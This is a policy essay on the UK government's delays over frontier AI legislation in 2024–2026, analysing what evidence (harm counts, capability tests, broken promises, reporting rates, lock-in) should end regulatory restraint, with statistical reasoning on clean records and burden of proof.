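In the 2024 King's Speech, which sets out a government's plans for legislation, a new Labour government promised binding rules for the most powerful AI models, but no bill followed. According to the UK Parliament record, a witness told a parliamentary committee in October 2025 that the consultation on the bill had reportedly slipped into the new year, and that ministers meant the bill to cover "tomorrow's models, not today's". The King's Speech of May 2026 contained no AI bill.

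Lord Harper, a former Conservative minister, asked why in a House of Lords debate on June 4 (Hansard, 2026). Baroness Lloyd replied for the government that existing regulators should regulate AI at the point of use, because it has many uses and they understand their own sectors. The 2024 paper had said much the same about most AI, but it made an exception for the most capable models because a single flaw in one could cause harm across many sectors at once. Lloyd did not address that exception or name any of the five conditions.

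Labour did not use its predecessor's tests to justify either promising to legislate or dropping that promise, though a new government doesn't have to keep such tests.

In September, after ten evidence sessions and more than 70 written submissions, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill, a single oversight body, bans on some uses and prior approval for other high-risk ones in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). Its chair, Alex Sobel, said that people could not wait for protection until the feared risks became real. The committee made 20 recommendations, and the government had two months to answer them, according to Rijo's *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (2026).

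Ministers gave mixed signals that autumn. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that Narayan, the AI minister, said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain, which a technology lawyer called an overstatement. On October 12, Narayan told Parliament that the government could not rely solely on AI companies to assess and manage the risks (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). In a speech the same day, he promised to "legislate wherever necessary" but added that no country could meet these challenges alone (*Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, 2026).

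A week later the government tabled an AI amendment to a cybersecurity bill already before Parliament. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the amendment was meant to help officials find out how AI cyber incidents happen, with detailed rules to follow after consultation. Smith (2026), in the critical opinion piece *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the clause more broadly, as allowing ministers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and make them test their models.

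At the end of November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). He plans to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to work towards a global code.

On December 6 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, went further in a BBC interview. He rejected compulsory independent testing of frontier models, pointing out that companies in the United States and China build most of them (Business Quarter, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, 2026). He said it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks go away (Corbett, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, 2026). He also warned that a British law could cut the country off from the newest models (Constantin, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not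 something any one country could pass’*, 2026).

### Whether anyone could have shown that the conditions held

The condition on voluntary measures looks easiest to meet, because the words "all relevant parties" mean that one unreliable company is enough to meet it. By late 2025, several companies had still not published the safety frameworks they promised in Seoul, and Anthropic later skipped the UK institute's tests for one model. Narayan came close to saying in the October statement that this condition had been met. By asking Parliament for new powers, the government also implied that its existing ones were not enough, at least for cyber incidents.

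The condition about existing safeguards is harder to judge. The institute's tests had led companies to fix flaws before release, so a minister could call the safeguards adequate. The committee looked at discrimination, privacy and the lack of remedies, and concluded that the safeguards were inadequate. Both could be right, because nobody had said how many unfixed flaws, or which harms, would make the safeguards inadequate.

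Reynolds's objection falls under the last condition, which requires confidence about the effects of a rule that Britain hasn't tried. Doubts about voluntary measures count in favour of legislation, but a minister who also doubts the legislation will wait.

Requiring all five conditions at once also makes the test stricter than it looks. If each condition had a 70 percent chance of convincing officials, and the five judgments were independent, the chance of officials accepting all five would be 0.7⁵, or about 17 percent. The conditions overlap, so the true figure would be higher, but a government could still think each condition was probably met and not act.

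Loss of access to models can at least be measured. Smith cites GovAI research that found developers delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in the UK and 11 percent in the EU, compared with the United States. Britain had no AI act, so its delays must have had other causes. The difference of four percentage points roughly indicates how many more releases might be delayed or withheld under stricter rules, though the EU's competition and data laws also differ from Britain's. Ministers could have said in 2024 how large an increase in delayed or withheld releases would count as "unduly" dampening innovation.

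Reynolds makes a reasonable case against a British licensing system, because a developer might skip a medium-sized market. The argument is weaker against incident reporting, which doesn't have to delay a release. It also has little to do with learning, because another year of waiting won't move the frontier developers to Britain. Anyone who accepts the argument today will probably still accept it in 2030.

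### Five kinds of evidence

A better exit condition would specify in advance what somebody has to measure. The table gives one example for each of five kinds of evidence. The numbers are illustrative, although the capability number matches a result from the UK institute's tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

| Evidence | A measurable version | Who would supply the data |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that has occurred | Five or more injuries in 20,000 checked uses | Hospitals, courts and surveys, with usage figures from companies |
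| Capability threshold | A model completes a full simulated network attack in three of ten attempts | A government institute, if developers give it access |
| Broken promises | Two frontier releases in a year without the promised testing | The government's own records |
| Failed learning | By a set date, companies with less than 80 percent of the market have filed incident figures | The agency that receives the filings, plus an outside estimate of the market |
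| Approaching lock-in | A quarter of hospitals would need more than a year to replace a model | Large users |

Evidence of harm persuades people most, but it is unreliable when there are few injuries to count. Suppose a government tolerates one injury per 10,000 uses, so it expects two in 20,000 and will act if it finds five or more. A product exactly at the tolerated rate would still reach five about 5 percent of the time by chance, causing a false alarm. A product twice as dangerous would stay below five about 63 percent of the time, and the government would then fail to act. Checking more uses reduces both errors.

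The test also requires the number of uses, which the US car safety regulator's crash reports lack. Slow or hidden harms may never reach the threshold. Surveys can help, as they did with teenage vaping.

Capability thresholds can give a warning before anyone is harmed, but they can also trigger too early, since a model that beats a simulated network may fail against a real one with alert defenders. If a model succeeds in three of ten attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 65 percent. Testers may also miss a dangerous ability if they don't know how to draw it out of the model, and Anthropic found its biology tests ambiguous even after a long laboratory trial. The UK government never expected its institute to certify models as safe, because it doubted that existing techniques could support such a judgment.

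The supply of this evidence could easily end, even where developers cooperate. In the Lords debate, Lord Tarassenko pointed out that a future government could close the institute overnight. He had proposed a bill to make it an independent body with functions set by law.

Broken promises show that a voluntary policy is failing, but not that a model is dangerous. A company may miss a testing date for a harmless reason, or because another government told it to, as the White House did in September. A single kept promise also proves little. Lord Young of Acton told the same debate that Anthropic's decision to give Mythos to the institute showed that AI companies had a commercial incentive to put safety first, but three months later the company skipped the institute's tests for a newer model.

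Using broken promises as evidence also rewards companies for promising less. A vague framework is hard to break, and Anthropic's rewriting of its policy shows that a company can withdraw a promise before it becomes inconvenient. A government that uses this test should therefore write the promises itself and ask every relevant company to sign the same text. The UK government warned in 2024 that voluntary measures would become much harder to manage if more companies built highly capable models, so the government would need to update the list of signatories regularly.

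Failed learning is the easiest of the five to measure, but governments have rarely used it as a reason to end restraint. Suppose the EPA had said in 2008 that it would end restraint unless its voluntary programme covered half of the nanoscale materials on the market. Within a year, its own estimate that about 90 percent of those materials had gone unreported would have shown that the programme had missed the target. Such a target would also give companies that want to avoid new rules a reason to submit their data.

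Missing data doesn't prove danger, since companies may ignore a reporting scheme because the form is long or the risk is trivial. Low participation therefore justifies making the reports compulsory, but not banning anything. Even with full participation, a scheme can fail, because companies can all file on time and say nothing useful. A government would have to specify what the reports contain, such as the number of uses and failures and the method of counting them.

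With lock-in, timing matters more than the level of evidence. A government has to start writing a rule early enough to finish it before losing the option to regulate. The US aviation regulator expected to need about five years for a final rule on spaceflight. If a government took that long over an AI rule, and began only when a closed model showed a dangerous ability, open models would have caught up years before the rule was finished.

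A standby power that ministers could use quickly would shorten the process. In September, British ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks (Howse, 2026, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*). For open models, such a power would have to apply before release.

False alarms about lock-in are likely because dependence on a useful product looks much like dependence on a harmful one. Hospitals that say they can't replace a model may also be exaggerating to avoid a rule. A government could test this claim by asking a few of them to run for a day without the model.

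### What a clean record proves

Governments often treat a quiet period as evidence of safety. Statisticians use a simple method called the rule of three to work out how much such a period proves.

The rule simplifies the equation behind the estimates for spaceflight and for Utah's prescription refills, in which p is the chance of harm in each case and n is the number of independent cases without harm:

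(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

This is the 95 percent upper bound. If the rate of harm were any higher, the chance of seeing at least one harmful case would have been more than 95 percent. The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero, but the record can't show that.

| Cases without harm | Upper bound on the rate of harm |
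|---|---|
| 600 | 1 in 200 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The first row gives the most that Utah's trial could show so far. To show an injury rate below 1 in 10,000, the company running the trial would need about 30,000 refills without an injury, or about 47,000 if there were a single injury. These figures assume that someone checks the outcome of every refill. If only one injury in ten is detected, the same conclusion would require about 300,000 refills with no known injury.

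This is fairly encouraging for ordinary harms. A popular AI product handles 30,000 cases very quickly, so a government that waits could learn a lot in a few months. Most of the time goes to checking the cases. If a clinician needs five minutes to review a refill, reviewing 30,000 takes 2,500 hours.

For catastrophes, each observation is a year or a new generation of models, and there are few of either. Ten years without an AI catastrophe would be compatible with an annual chance as high as 26 percent. Bringing that figure down to 1 percent would take about 300 years without one. A government worried about catastrophes can't wait for a track record, so it has to rely on tests of capability and on smaller warning signs.

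Near misses are more common than disasters, so they accumulate faster. Narayan told Parliament in October that the government was considering how organisations could identify and report them under the cybersecurity bill. Nobody knows how many near misses occur for each AI catastrophe, so a count of near misses can't be used to calculate the probability of one. The count can still show whether a known problem is getting worse.

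### Where the arithmetic fails for AI

Independence is the weakest assumption. Thirty thousand patients who use the same model also share its flaws, so their cases are much less informative than 30,000 separate tests. Survey researchers correct for this by dividing the number of cases by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of cases in each group and ρ (rho) measures how alike the cases within a group are, from 0 to 1. Suppose the 30,000 cases come from 30 versions of a model, with 1,000 cases each, and ρ is 0.1. The divisor is about 101, so the cases are worth only about 297 independent ones. The upper bound rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 100. The correction is rough for rare events, but it shows how quickly a large number of cases can lose its value.

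The rule also assumes that future cases will resemble past ones, but evidence from one model only partly applies to the next. People who want to misuse a model also don't behave like a random sample of users. They keep trying until something works and then tell others, so a million harmless conversations are weak evidence about what a determined attacker could do.

Deliberate testing can partly make up for this. A skilled tester who looks for the worst case may find in a week a flaw that ordinary use would not expose for years. This is one reason to prefer active testing to passive waiting, whatever a government thinks about regulation.

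### When waiting is still justified

A government has good grounds to keep waiting if it can say what it expects to learn and by when, if the data are arriving, and if it will still be able to act on them. The harm in the meantime also has to be tolerable and, ideally, reversible.

In the hiring tool example, suppose employers responsible for 85 percent of automated rejections have filed their figures, random checks confirm them, and most tools treat men and women about equally. A trial comparing audited tools with unaudited ones will report in nine months, and employers say they could switch tools in three months. Requiring audits would be premature, because the trial might show that they don't work. The few tools whose figures show unequal treatment would still break equality law, and the regulator would know which ones they were.

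If the trial's results arrive on time but are unclear, ministers may want another year, and they may be right. But they should have to say which result would change their minds. If no result would, they have decided not to regulate and should defend that decision.

Burnham's wish for international principles could meet this standard. Britain's presidency of the G20 ends in 2027, so the government could say now which principles it hopes to agree on by then and what it will legislate at home if the talks fail. Without a deadline, negotiations could delay a British law indefinitely.

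### Who should have to prove what

The evidence at the end of a waiting period will often be mixed, so much depends on what happens if nobody proves anything. The burden of proof can be written as a simple comparison. Let p now be the probability that an AI product is dangerous. Let H be the loss from failing to regulate a dangerous product, and C the loss from regulating a harmless one. Regulation is the better bet when pH is greater than (1 − p)C, which means when

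p > C / (C + H)

If a mistaken rule would waste $10 million and a missing rule would allow $90 million of harm, the government should act once the probability of danger exceeds 10 percent. If the losses were reversed, it should wait until that probability exceeds 90 percent.

The burden of proof should therefore depend on the rule. Compulsory incident reports cost little if the product turns out safe, so companies that oppose them should have to show why the government can do without the information. A ban on a widely used product could be very expensive, so its supporters should need strong evidence when the harm it would prevent is moderate. For possible catastrophes, H is so large that even a small probability could justify strict rules. But people could then justify anything by imagining a bad enough scenario, which is why Carpenter warned against basing policy on the most frightening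 one.

Developers hold most of the evidence, and they gain by keeping it private if restraint continues until a government proves danger. They have a reason to publish the evidence if restraint instead ends unless somebody shows that it is working.

The main argument for letting a bar on AI regulation expire automatically is that an expiry that comes too early does limited damage. It creates no new rules and only restores the government's power to write them. Dickinson and Frazier want AI statutes to expire unless evidence justifies renewing them, and it would be consistent to treat a statute that forbids AI rules the same way.

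A late rule may also be blunt. Baroness Harding, a Conservative peer, told the Lords that years of inaction on social media had led to a huge amount of harm and then to calls for a ban. Four months later, in his October speech, Narayan said he was proud to have announced a social media ban for children under 16.

Some objections to automatic expiry are practical. A fixed date may arrive before the evidence is available. Congress was right to extend its bar in 2012 because private spaceflight companies had flown so little. Companies also find it hard to plan around a date when the law might change, and if a federal bar on state AI laws lapsed, dozens of dormant state rules could come into force at once. Expiry is more harmful if a prewritten rule takes effect on that date, because its drafters won't have had the evidence that the waiting period was supposed to produce.

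An expiry date also doesn't guarantee that restraint will end. Congress extended the spaceflight bar even though RAND's researchers and the US aviation regulator had both advised letting it end, and no legislature can stop a later one from doing the same. An expiry date does at least force members to vote for more waiting, whereas Britain's policy had no end date and could continue for years without a vote.

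A law could make routine extensions harder by allowing only a single one-year extension, and only if companies had met the reporting targets. It could also require an independent review at least six months before the deadline, so that officials would not face Utah's problem of deciding on an extension while still checking the figures.
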